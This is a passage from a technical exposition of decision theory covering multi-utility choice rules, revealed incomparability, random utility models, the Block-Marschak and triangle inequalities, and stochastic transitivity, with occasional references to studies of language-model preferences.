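An agent whose preferences have a multi-utility representation has two natural rules for what it should accept. Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every utility function in the set. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, rules out an option unless it is best under at least one function. Prospectism applies E-admissibility in the opaque sweetening case.

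Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) under two functions. Maximality accepts all three because no option beats another under both functions. E-admissibility rejects the third because it is not best under either function.

The two rules always agree on pairs. The compromise is best under the second function when the only alternative is (1, 0), and under the first when the only alternative is (0, 1). It therefore corresponds to c in Alva and Doğan's example, and E-admissibility violates gamma. Levi, in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, stresses that pairwise comparisons can't always settle which option to choose. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* points out that E-admissibility doesn't even give the agent a preference ordering over its options. Both rules satisfy path independence, and De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*,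 gives axioms that characterise each rule when the uncertainty is about probabilities.

The rules agree more closely when mixtures are allowed. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) has an expected score of 0.5 under both functions, which is higher than the compromise's score under either, so maximality now rejects the compromise too. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a similar example with a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. The menu includes a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The fixed bet is maximal but not E-admissible. Choosing the second bet with probability 0.2 and the third with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the fixed bet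 pays.

Troffaes takes this as a reason not to consider the safe bet optimal. The argument is strong if the agent can randomise, and a computer program usually can. It is weaker if the agent must choose one of the original options, because it then can't choose the mixture that beats the safe bet. The safe bet also has the highest worst-case expected payoff of any bet on Troffaes's menu, so a cautious agent may have good reason to take it.

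The rules also differ in how much they depend on the choice of utility functions. Adding an average of two functions to the set doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it doesn't affect which options are maximal, but it can change which are E-admissible. If the compromise scored (0.6, 0.6), it still wouldn't be best under either original function, but it would be best under their average, where the other two options score 0.5. A designer who applies E-admissibility to several reward models must therefore decide whether to include their averages.

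If the set of probabilities includes all averages of its members, adding all mixtures to the menu makes E-admissibility and maximality agree in our example. Without those averages, E-admissibility would reject every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), although maximality accepts them all. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the rules can still differ if a set includes all averages but leaves out some of its boundary points.

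### Revealing incomparability

According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose "is not preferred to" as his basic relation. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006), Eliaz and Ok argue that choices can sometimes distinguish the two.

If an agent is indifferent between two options, anything that rules out one also rules out the other. So to test whether an agent that accepts both X and Y from {X, Y} is indifferent between them, we can look for a third option that rules out only one. In the aid program example, X⁺ is such an option. This is the small-improvement test applied to menus, and a violation of beta counts as evidence of a gap in the agent's preferences.

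Eliaz and Ok replace the weak axiom of revealed preference with a less demanding condition, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. Suppose an agent accepts certain options from a menu that also contains y. The original axiom requires the agent to accept y as well if it has ever accepted y from a menu containing at least one of those options. The less demanding axiom requires this only if, for each of those options, the agent has accepted y from some menu containing that option.

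The program accepts X⁺ and Y from {X, X⁺, Y}. It has accepted X when Y was available, so the original axiom requires it to accept X here too. But it has never accepted X when X⁺ was available, so the weaker axiom lets it reject X. *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* (Lombardi, 2007) shows that an agent satisfies the weaker axiom exactly when it accepts no dominated option and, for every option it rejects, accepts one that dominates it.

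The method shares the weaknesses of the small-improvement test. It needs a suitable third option, and it assumes that indifference is transitive, so the tea drinker's choices would wrongly suggest a gap in her preferences.

A harder problem is that we usually see an agent pick only one option. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a single pick reveals a preference only if we assume completeness. The program always picks X⁺ over X, but it may pick either option from {X, Y} and from {X⁺, Y}. Of the four possible combinations, three fit a complete and transitive ranking. In the fourth, it picks X over Y, Y over X⁺ and X⁺ over X, which looks like a cycle. An observer could therefore mistake the same incomplete preferences for complete and transitive ones or for cyclic ones, depending on which options the program happens to pick.

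Experimenters can avoid this by letting people choose several options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) offered 138 people 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. He later drew one menu at random for each person. Anyone who had selected everything on it got a random pair. The others chose again from the same menu, and lost some cash if they took a pair they hadn't selected before. An agent that maximises utility therefore has no reason to select an inferior option.

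People selected both options on 16 per cent of the two-option menus. Gerasimou measured consistency by how many of a person's 50 choices he would have to remove for the rest to fit a utility function. The number was 15 or fewer for 100 people, and never below 25 for simulated people who chose at random. Of these 100 people, 83 had at least one indifference in the ranking that best fitted their choices. But Gerasimou set out to measure indifference, and someone who found two options incomparable might also have selected both.

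Another approach is to let people postpone choosing, as Manzini and Mariotti suggested. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studied people who sometimes deferred and whose choices were imperfectly consistent. For most of them, a model with incomplete but transitive preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. In this model, people choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others. But people may also defer because they dislike every option.

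Benavoli and colleagues show how a machine could learn from choices in which a person picks several options at once. They simulated a person with two hidden utility functions and gave their learning method 100 of the person's choices among 60 options. It recovered two functions that were close to the originals up to a change of scale. If the simulated person had picked only one option each time, the 100 choices would have provided much less information about the second function.

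### When the menu changes the choice

All these conditions assume that the agent's view of an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The attraction effect is a well-known exception. When two options are hard to compare, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them makes people more likely to choose that one. If X⁻ teaches only one person to read, adding it to {X, Y} may lead people to choose X. Someone who takes only Y from {X, Y} but X from {X, X⁻, Y} violates alpha. When choices are random, the effect violates alpha's counterpart, regularity, which requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

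An agent with incomplete preferences could show the effect without violating alpha. Suppose it accepts both X and Y from {X, Y}, but uses X⁻ as a tie-breaker and accepts only X from {X, Y, X⁻}. This breaks gamma, because it accepts Y from {X, Y} and from {X⁻, Y} but not from the combined menu. If we see only one pick from each menu, and the agent happens to pick Y from {X, Y}, we would wrongly conclude that it violates alpha.

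Sen argued that violating alpha can be reasonable. One of his examples is a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. She takes the small piece when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium piece if the host adds a large one. One reply is that we have described her options badly, since taking the largest piece is a different act from taking the same piece when a larger one is there. That makes her choices consistent, but if we may always redescribe options, alpha rules out nothing, and neither does a utility function that depends on the menu. The guest's rule is still easy to test, because if she takes the second-largest piece from every menu, we can predict all her choices from a ranking by size.

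In other cases, the agent learns something from the menu. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when offered chicken or steak, but steak when the restaurant also serves frog's legs. Sen's explanation was that the diner learns something about the restaurant from the menu. Suppose a good steak has a utility of 10, a bad one 2 and chicken 5. If the diner thinks the chance of a good steak is 0.3, steak has an expected utility of 4.4, so he orders chicken. If he takes frog's legs as a sign of a skilled cook and raises his estimate to 0.8, steak has an expected utility of 8.4, so he orders steak and violates alpha, although his utilities have not changed.

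Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering what the agent wants and believes. An experimenter can sometimes test whether the agent's beliefs explain an apparent inconsistency. If we tell the diner beforehand that the cook is excellent, he should order steak whether or not the restaurant serves frog's legs. If frog's legs still affect his order, what he infers from them about the cook can't be the whole explanation.

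## Random utility models

The conditions in the last section apply when we know which options an agent accepts on each menu, but often we know only how frequently it picks each one. Strzalecki (2025), in *Random Utility*, notes that choices vary in both psychologists' experiments on perception and economists' experiments on choice. We can represent an agent whose choices vary with a random utility model, which is a probability distribution over rankings. For each choice, the agent draws a ranking from this distribution and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu.

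Each ranking is complete and transitive and has no ties. Suppose a café customer ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice on 60 per cent of mornings, and has the reverse ranking on the rest. From the full menu she picks coffee 60 per cent of the time and juice 40 per cent, and never picks tea. When the café runs out of coffee, she picks tea 60 per cent of the time.

The agent's preferences may depend on something we don't observe rather than on a random device inside it, according to Lin (2026) in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*.

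An agent has a positive probability of picking exactly those options that come top in at least one ranking it might draw. Alva and Doğan's path-independent agents accept options by the same rule, applied to a list of rankings, so a random utility model is like such a list with a probability attached to each ranking.

### Scores with independent noise

An independent-noise model gives each option x a fixed score u(x). At each choice, the agent adds a random error to every score and takes the option with the highest total. The errors are independent and have the same distribution. Ordering the options by their totals gives the random ranking that the agent draws in a random utility model, so the independent-noise model is a special case.

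In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model whose simplest version has normally distributed errors. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the difference between two errors is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

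Another error distribution gives a simple formula for menus of any size. Imagine that each option x has an alarm that goes off at a random time, at a constant rate w(x), and that the agent takes the option whose alarm goes off first. The probability density for x's alarm going off at time t is w(x)e^(−w(x)t). Each other alarm y is still silent at that time with probability e^(−w(y)t). Multiplying these together and integrating over t gives

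p(x | A) = w(x) / Σ w(y)

where the sum covers every option y on menu A, including x.

This is an independent-noise model. We can write the time of x's alarm as E/w(x), where E is the random time of an alarm with rate 1. The earliest alarm has the highest value of −log(E/w(x)), which equals log w(x) − log E. So the score of x is log w(x), and the noise is −log E, which has the same distribution for every option, called the Gumbel distribution.

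The formula is known as Luce's rule. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the assumption that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both. For two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)), or 1/(1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))) in terms of scores. Boltzmann rationality is Luce's rule with w(x) = exp(β × the expected utility of x).

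Normal and Gumbel noise often give similar probabilities for choices between two options. The Boltzmann agent in the first section picks Cardiff over Bangkok 62 per cent of the time and Cardiff over Amsterdam 88 per cent. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, it would pick Cardiff over Bangkok 61 per cent of the time and over Amsterdam 86 per cent.

### Near-duplicates

The assumption that the noise is independent matters much more. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which she doesn't care about. We would expect her to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

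Luce's rule instead gives each option a probability of 1/3. The car and the red bus are equally likely to be chosen when they are the only options, so they must remain equally likely when the blue bus is added, as must the two buses. If the rule were right, the company could reduce the probability of driving from 1/2 to 1/3 just by painting some of its buses.

A different noise distribution wouldn't help. In an independent-noise model, options that always split evenly in pairs have interchangeable totals, so each of the three must win a third of the time. But a random utility model can give the shares we expect, if its rankings keep the buses together. For example, the commuter could be equally likely to draw each of these rankings:

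- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
- blue bus, red bus, car

The two buses' scores now share most of their noise, so both go up on a day when she feels like taking the bus.

Independent-noise models also fail to describe an agent that picks one of its objectives at random. Suppose the aid program tosses a coin at each choice. On heads, it compares projects by how many people learn to read, and on tails, by how many reach sixty, using the other objective to break ties. It picks X over Y half the time, and the improved project X⁺ over Y half the time too. An independent-noise model would then require the program to pick X⁺ over X half the time, but the program always picks X⁺ over X.

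This is the small-improvement test applied to choice probabilities, and here it can mislead us. The program ranks X and Y at every draw, but the improvement to X doesn't change how often the program picks it over Y, as we would expect if the two were incomparable.

### Regularity and the Block-Marschak inequalities

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, alpha's counterpart for choice probabilities, which says that removing options from a menu never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. If a ranking puts x highest on a menu, x stays highest when other options are removed, so every ranking that leads the agent to pick x from the larger menu also leads it to pick x from the smaller one. Random utility models therefore cannot produce the attraction effect.

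With three options, we can calculate the probability of every ranking. Suppose an agent chooses with these probabilities.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| {a, c} | 0.7 | | 0.3 |
| {b, c} | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The agent picks b from {b, c} if it draws abc, bac or bca, where abc is the ranking with a first and c last. It picks b from the full menu if it draws bac or bca. The probability of abc is therefore the difference between the probabilities of these two choices, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The probabilities of the other five rankings can be calculated the same way.

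| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| acb | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bac | 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| bca | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cab | 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cba | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

These differences add up to 1, and regularity ensures that none is negative. So for three options, a random utility model fits whenever regularity holds. If the agent picked a from {a, b} only 45 per cent of the time, the ranking cab would need a probability of −0.05, so no random utility model would fit.

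With four or more options, regularity no longer guarantees that a random utility model can represent the choice probabilities. Suppose the probability of choosing a is 0.5 from {a, b}, 0.4 from {a, b, c}, 0.4 from {a, b, d} and 0.2 from {a, b, c, d}. Adding d reduces a's probability by 0.1 when the menu is {a, b} but by 0.2 when it is {a, b, c}. In a random utility model, the second reduction can't be larger than the first. The second is the total probability of the rankings in which a beats b and c but loses to d, and all of those rankings also count toward the first, which only requires that a beats b and loses to d.

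H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak published the general condition in 1960. For an option x on a menu A, let q(x, A) be the probability that x comes highest on A but below every option that isn't on A. In the form given by *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), we can calculate this from choice probabilities as

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) p(x | B)

where the sum covers every menu B that contains all of A, and |B| is the number of options on B. The Block-Marschak inequalities require that no q(x, A) be negative. In the example with four options, q(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

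For three options there are three kinds of inequality, which the earlier agent satisfies:

- q(a, {a, b, c}) = p(a | {a, b, c}) = 0.5, the probability that a comes first.
- q(a, {a, b}) = p(a | {a, b}) − p(a | {a, b, c}) = 0.1, the probability of the ranking cab.
- q(a, {a}) = 1 − p(a | {a, b}) − p(a | {a, c}) + p(a | {a, b, c}) = 0.2, the probability that a comes last.

Block and Marschak showed that every random utility model satisfies the inequalities. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts that Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if choice probabilities satisfy all the inequalities, some random utility model produces those probabilities.

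A later proof by Samuel Fiorini (2004) shows why. It uses a network in which each point is a set of options still to be ranked. A ranking is a route that starts at the full set and removes the options one at a time, in ranked order, until none are left. The step that removes x from the set A carries an amount q(x, A), the share of rankings that take that step. Because the choice probabilities on each menu add up to 1, the amount that enters each point equals the amount that leaves it. If no amount is negative, we can divide the flow into routes, and the amount on each route is the probability of that ranking.

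### Choices from pairs

Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities from every menu, and ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) compares Falmagne's theorem with a 1990 theorem by Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter that holds even when we observe only some menus.

To apply McFadden and Richter's condition, we list some menus, with repeats allowed, and select one option from each. We then find m, the largest number of selected options that any single ranking puts at the top of their menus. Under a random utility model, the probabilities of the selected options can't add up to more than m, because their sum is the average number that a ranking puts on top. McFadden and Richter proved that if every such list satisfies this bound, some random utility model fits the probabilities. The disadvantage is that there are infinitely many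 lists to check.

Short lists can still be useful. Select x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. No ranking puts all three at the top, so if P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2

Since P(z, x) = 1 − P(x, z), this is equivalent to the triangle inequality, P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1, which Regenwetter and colleagues used to test Tversky's data.

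For three options, we can treat P(x, y), P(y, z) and P(z, x) as the coordinates of a point in a cube. At each of the cube's eight corners, the agent always makes the same choice from each pair. Six corners represent rankings, and the other two represent cycles. A random utility model is a weighted average of the six rankings, so its possible points form the cube with the two cyclic corners cut off by the triangle inequalities.

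The equivalent shape for any number of options is the linear ordering polytope. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, explain that pairwise probabilities can come from a distribution over rankings if and only if they lie inside this polytope. The triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely only for up to five options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven moral principles in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, so they needed a different test.

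Choice probabilities over six options can satisfy every triangle inequality even when no random utility model produces them. Call the options a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose the agent chooses evenly between any two a's, between any two b's, and between an a and the b with the same number, but always chooses a b over an a with a different number. These probabilities satisfy the inequalities. In a random utility model, every ranking drawn would have b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁. If a ranking also had a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂, it would contain the cycle a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > b₂ > a₁. The same is true for any other two numbers, so at most one a can rank above the b with its number in each draw. But each of the three a's must do so half the time, so their probabilities would add up to 3/2, which is impossible for events that exclude each other.

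The full list of inequalities quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of options grows. Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list for more than seven options, and the list for eight has at least 488,602,996 inequalities. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), a manageable description that works for any number of options appears unattainable because a related problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently.

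Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the list of inequalities by using flows through networks. For rankings, we can search Fiorini's network for a flow that reproduces the observed pairwise probabilities. With eight options, this network has 1,024 steps, and the only inequalities we need are that the flow along each step is not negative.

### Majority cycles from transitive rankings

The professor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example ranked three meeting places transitively every day, but her majority choices formed a cycle. An agent that scores each option independently can also have such a cycle. For example, it could roll a separate die for each option on the menu and choose the option with the highest number. Option A's die shows 2, 4 or 9, B's shows 1, 6 or 8, and C's shows 3, 5 or 7, with each number equally likely.

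A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, so A beats B in 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 of the 9 combinations. B beats C in 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, and C beats A in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The agent therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 5/9. These probabilities add up to 15/9, which is less than 2, so they satisfy the triangle inequality. When all three options are available, the agent picks A and B with probability 10/27 each and C with probability 7/27.

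A model with independent errors that all have the same distribution can't produce this cycle. In such a model, the option with the higher score wins at least half the time, so a cycle of majorities would require a cycle of scores, which is impossible. The dice are independent and all average 5, so their cycle comes entirely from differences in how the numbers are spread on each die.

Majority choices can also follow a ranking even when no random utility model fits. In one of Wasson and colleagues' examples, an agent always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time. Under a random utility model, every ranking the agent draws would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, so it would always choose x over z.

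### Different distributions with the same choices

Even if a random utility model fits, we may not be able to tell which rankings the agent draws. Compare two agents:

- The first draws abcd half the time and badc half the time.
- The second draws abdc half the time and bacd half the time.

Both agents pick a half the time and b half the time from any menu that contains both. If only one of the two is available, they always pick it. From {c, d}, they pick each option half the time. Their choice probabilities are therefore identical on every menu, although they never draw the same ranking. Whenever they prefer a to b, the first agent prefers c to d and the second prefers d to c. We can't observe this difference because each choice shows us only the highest-ranked available option in one ranking.

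In Fiorini's network, the two routes meet after removing a and b and then separate again. Swapping their remaining steps gives the other agent's rankings without changing the amount each step carries. No such swap is possible with three options, so we could calculate the probability of each ranking from the table.

We could restore uniqueness by allowing only certain rankings, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the share of all rankings such a model can allow quickly approaches zero as the number of options grows.

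Lin describes another approach, by Elchin Suleymanov, which selects one of the distributions that fit. It requires that, given which options fill the first few places, the order of those options is independent of the order of the rest. In the example, this gives each of the four rankings a probability of 1/4. But this selection is a convention, and the agent may actually be the first or the second one.

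### Random expected utility

Choices between lotteries can distinguish the two agents. Suppose each agent draws a utility function over the prizes a, b, c and d, then picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. There are four lotteries, each giving an even chance of two prizes: a or c, a or d, b or c, and b or d. The first agent picks "a or c" when its utility function ranks the prizes abcd, and "b or d" when it ranks them badc. The second agent always picks either "a or d" or "b or c".

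This is a random expected utility model. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in *Random expected utility* (2006) that such a model fits an agent's choice probabilities if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Monotone: adding lotteries to a menu never makes an existing lottery more likely to be chosen. This is regularity.
- Linear: if we mix every lottery on a menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, the choice probabilities stay the same. This is the counterpart of independence.
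- Extreme: the agent never picks a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries on the menu.
- Mixture continuous: if we combine menus by mixing their lotteries, the choice probabilities change continuously with the proportions.

The third condition holds because a mixture's expected utility lies between those of its parts. The mixture can tie for the highest expected utility but can't be the only best option, and the model requires ties to have probability zero. Regularity can replace the longer list of Block-Marschak inequalities here because the other conditions restrict choices so much.

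Gul and Pesendorfer also proved that choice probabilities determine the distribution of utility functions. In the three-city example, suppose Amsterdam always has utility 0 and Cardiff always has utility 1, so only Bangkok's utility varies. We offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability t and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent picks the lottery when Bangkok's utility is less than t, so by varying t we can learn how often Bangkok's utility is below any given number.

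Suppose the agent never picks the lottery when t is below 25 per cent, picks it half the time when t is between 25 and 75 per cent, and always picks it when t is above 75 per cent. Then Bangkok's utility is 1/4 half the time and 3/4 half the time. The same two utility functions represented the agent with no settled view on how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok. That agent has no preference when t is between 25 and 75 per cent, and its set of functions doesn't determine how often it will pick the lottery. A random expected utility model adds a probability for each function, but it also assumes that the agent has a complete ranking at each draw.

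Lin gives a short proof for more than three money prizes. Comparing one lottery with others close to it reveals the distribution of every weighted sum of the prizes' utilities. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

The proof works because an agent that maximises expected utility makes the same trade-offs between probabilities at every lottery, but agents who make the choices in Allais's example don't. For such an agent, we may know how often it makes each trade-off at one lottery and at another, without knowing which trade-offs go together in the same draw. We had the same problem with the agent that draws abcd or badc and the agent that draws abdc or bacd.

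Lin shows that the distribution is still unique for disappointment aversion, a model that adds one parameter to expected utility to measure how much the agent dislikes getting less than the lottery is worth to it. For weighted expected utility, the form SSB utility takes when preferences are transitive, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

### Two uses of the name

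Some machine-learning researchers use "random utility model" only for independent-noise models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) define the term this way in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and say that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if an agent chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The dice violate this condition, so the claim is false for random utility models in the general sense.

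The meaning of "random utility model" also varies within machine learning. *Discrete choice and applications*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, allows any distribution over lists of utilities, which is close to how economists use the term.

A test can reject independent-noise models without rejecting random utility models in general. Chawla and colleagues reject independent-noise models for language models' choices and propose a mixture instead. At each choice, their model draws one of several sets of scores, then either applies the Bradley-Terry rule to those scores or picks at random. Both methods are equivalent to drawing a ranking, so the mixture is a random utility model in the general sense. Rejecting the general model requires evidence such as a violation of the triangle inequality.

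### Whether such an agent maximises utility

An agent with random utility maximises a utility function at each draw. If it has random expected utility, it also obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms at that draw. But, as with any random policy, no single utility function over the options determines its choice probabilities.

Averaging the functions doesn't solve this. In the city example, the average function gives Bangkok a utility of 1/2. An agent that maximised it would always choose a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam over Bangkok, whereas the random agent chooses that lottery only half the time. In the dice example, the average scores are all equal, yet the majority choices form a cycle.

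Unsurprisingly, every member of a population can maximise utility while the group as a whole doesn't. Whether a single agent maximises utility depends on what we count as its utility. The Boltzmann agent picks Bangkok over Cardiff 38 per cent of the time. If the noise is part of its utility, it preferred Bangkok on those occasions and always chose the better option. If its utility is only the fixed score, Cardiff was always better, and 38 per cent of its choices were mistakes.

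## Other explanations of random choice

In a random utility model, an agent's choices vary because it draws a new ranking each time. But an agent that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time could also have a fixed ranking that places A above B and choose B by mistake, randomise on purpose, or have no preference between the two and pick one arbitrarily. These explanations often lead to exactly the same choice probabilities, though some data can separate them.

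### A fixed ranking with errors

If an agent ranks x above y and y above z but sometimes slips, we would expect it to pick x over z more often than not. Stochastic transitivity states this expectation in three strengths. Suppose that P(x, y) and P(y, z), the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z, are both at least 1/2. Then:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least 1/2.
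- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak form means that the agent's majority choices are transitive, if an even split counts as a tie. For a finite set of options, some fixed ranking then predicts at least half of the agent's choices from every pair. The converse holds if the agent never splits its choices from a pair exactly evenly. Wasson and colleagues' weak utility model requires such a ranking to exist. Their stricter high certainty model requires the ranking to predict at least 90 per cent of the choices from every pair.

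Independent, identically distributed noise implies the strong form. The agent picks x over y if the error on y exceeds the error on x by less than u(x) − u(y). Let F(d) be the probability that the difference between two errors is less than d, so that P(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y)). Both errors have the same distribution, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and F(0) = 1/2. F(d) never falls as d grows, and it is below 1/2 when d is negative. So if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). The utility gap between x and z is then at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so P(x, z) is at least as large as both P(x, y) and P(y, z).

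The table compares these conditions with the triangle inequality, which every random utility model satisfies.

| P(x, y), P(y, z), P(x, z) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1, 0.6, 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that chooses x over y with probability 1, y over z with probability 1 and x over z with probability 0.6 can't be drawing rankings at random, because 1 + 1 − 0.6 is more than 1. But the ranking x, y, z predicts more than half of its choices from every pair. The agent might rank x above y and y above z, never have compared x with z, and pick between those two arbitrarily. Even an agent that fits the high certainty model can violate the triangle inequality. If the last probability were 0.9, the agent would pass the 90 per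 cent test, but 1 + 1 − 0.9 is still more than 1.

With the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the majority choices form a cycle, so no fixed ranking predicts at least half of the choices from every pair. A mixture of rankings can produce this pattern, as it did with the professor's choices of meeting places. For example, the agent could draw one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy 80 per cent of the time and one of the other three 20 per cent of the time, with equal chances within each group.

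These two patterns clearly distinguish the explanations, but many agents will show neither. If an agent satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, then P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) is no more than the larger of the first two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The agent therefore satisfies the triangle inequality too, and with up to five options, some random utility model fits its choices from pairs. Small samples are also a problem. With 20 choices per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, an estimated probability of 0.4 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so we couldn't reliably distinguish it from 0.5.

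Stochastic transitivity concerns only choices from pairs. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) also compares agents on larger menus. It converts an agent's choice probabilities into a family of ordinary choice functions, one for each value of a parameter, and checks whether each function is consistent. The method detects failures of stochastic transitivity, as well as conflicts between choices from a menu and those from smaller menus inside it.

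Some choices that look like errors may be experiments. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes an agent that usually takes the best option on a menu but tries the second best with some small probability. Suppose that probability is 10 per cent and the agent ranks x above y and y above z. It picks z 10 per cent of the time from {x, z} and from {y, z}, but never from the full menu, where z is third best. A random utility model gives the same probabilities if the agent draws the ranking xyz 80 per cent of the time, and xzy and yzx 10 per cent each. We could distinguish the two explanations by withholding feedback. An agent that tries options to learn about them would then have no reason to continue, whereas an agent whose ranking changes would keep varying its choices.

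### Randomising on purpose

As we saw earlier, no utility function over the options can make a random policy the only optimal one. The result no longer holds if the agent also values randomness itself. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents that choose the probabilities p(x) to maximise

Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ c(p(x))

where c is a convex function. The most common choice of c is τ p log p, where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The second part of the formula is then a bonus of τ times the entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same option and highest if it picks every option equally often.

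When the probabilities are optimal, moving a small amount of probability from one option to another can't increase the objective, so u(x) − τ log p(x) must be the same for every option. This means log p(x) equals u(x)/τ minus a constant, so p(x) is proportional to exp(u(x)/τ). This is Luce's rule, and also Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/τ.

In the three-city example, the agent's utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and τ is 1/2. Always picking Cardiff gives the agent a utility of 1 and no bonus, for a total of 1. Picking each city a third of the time gives it an expected utility of 0.58 and a bonus of 0.55, for a total of 1.13. The highest total it can get is 1.28, by picking Cardiff 57 per cent of the time, Bangkok 35 per cent and Amsterdam 8 per cent. These are the same probabilities as before, but now each choice of Amsterdam is part of an optimal plan.

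An agent that adds independent Gumbel noise to a fixed score for each option would choose from every menu with the same probabilities as an agent that values entropy. So even unlimited data about an agent's choices from menus couldn't tell us whether it values entropy or makes errors. The formula also has several interpretations. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that c may represent the effort of taking care, in which case the agent tolerates some mistakes because preventing them would take too much effort. They also show that an agent unsure of its own utility function may randomise as a hedge, as if an opponent would choose the true utilities to its disadvantage.

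Other versions of c are easier to distinguish from a random draw of rankings. For any c of the kind that Fudenberg and colleagues study, if the agent picks one option more often than another on some menu, it does so on every menu that contains both. The commuter who drives half the time and takes each of two equivalent buses a quarter of the time breaks this rule, because she picks the car and the red bus equally often when the blue bus is unavailable. A mixture of rankings fits her choices, but no c of this kind does.

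Conversely, Fudenberg and colleagues note that with four or more options, some of these agents' choice probabilities fit no random utility model. This cannot happen with three options. An agent of this kind always satisfies regularity, meaning that adding an option never makes it more likely to pick an existing one, and with three options regularity is enough for some random utility model to fit.

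Choices between two options don't help distinguish these agents from agents with independent noise. In such choices, the probability of picking x over y depends on u(x) − u(y) and never falls as that difference grows, so these agents also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

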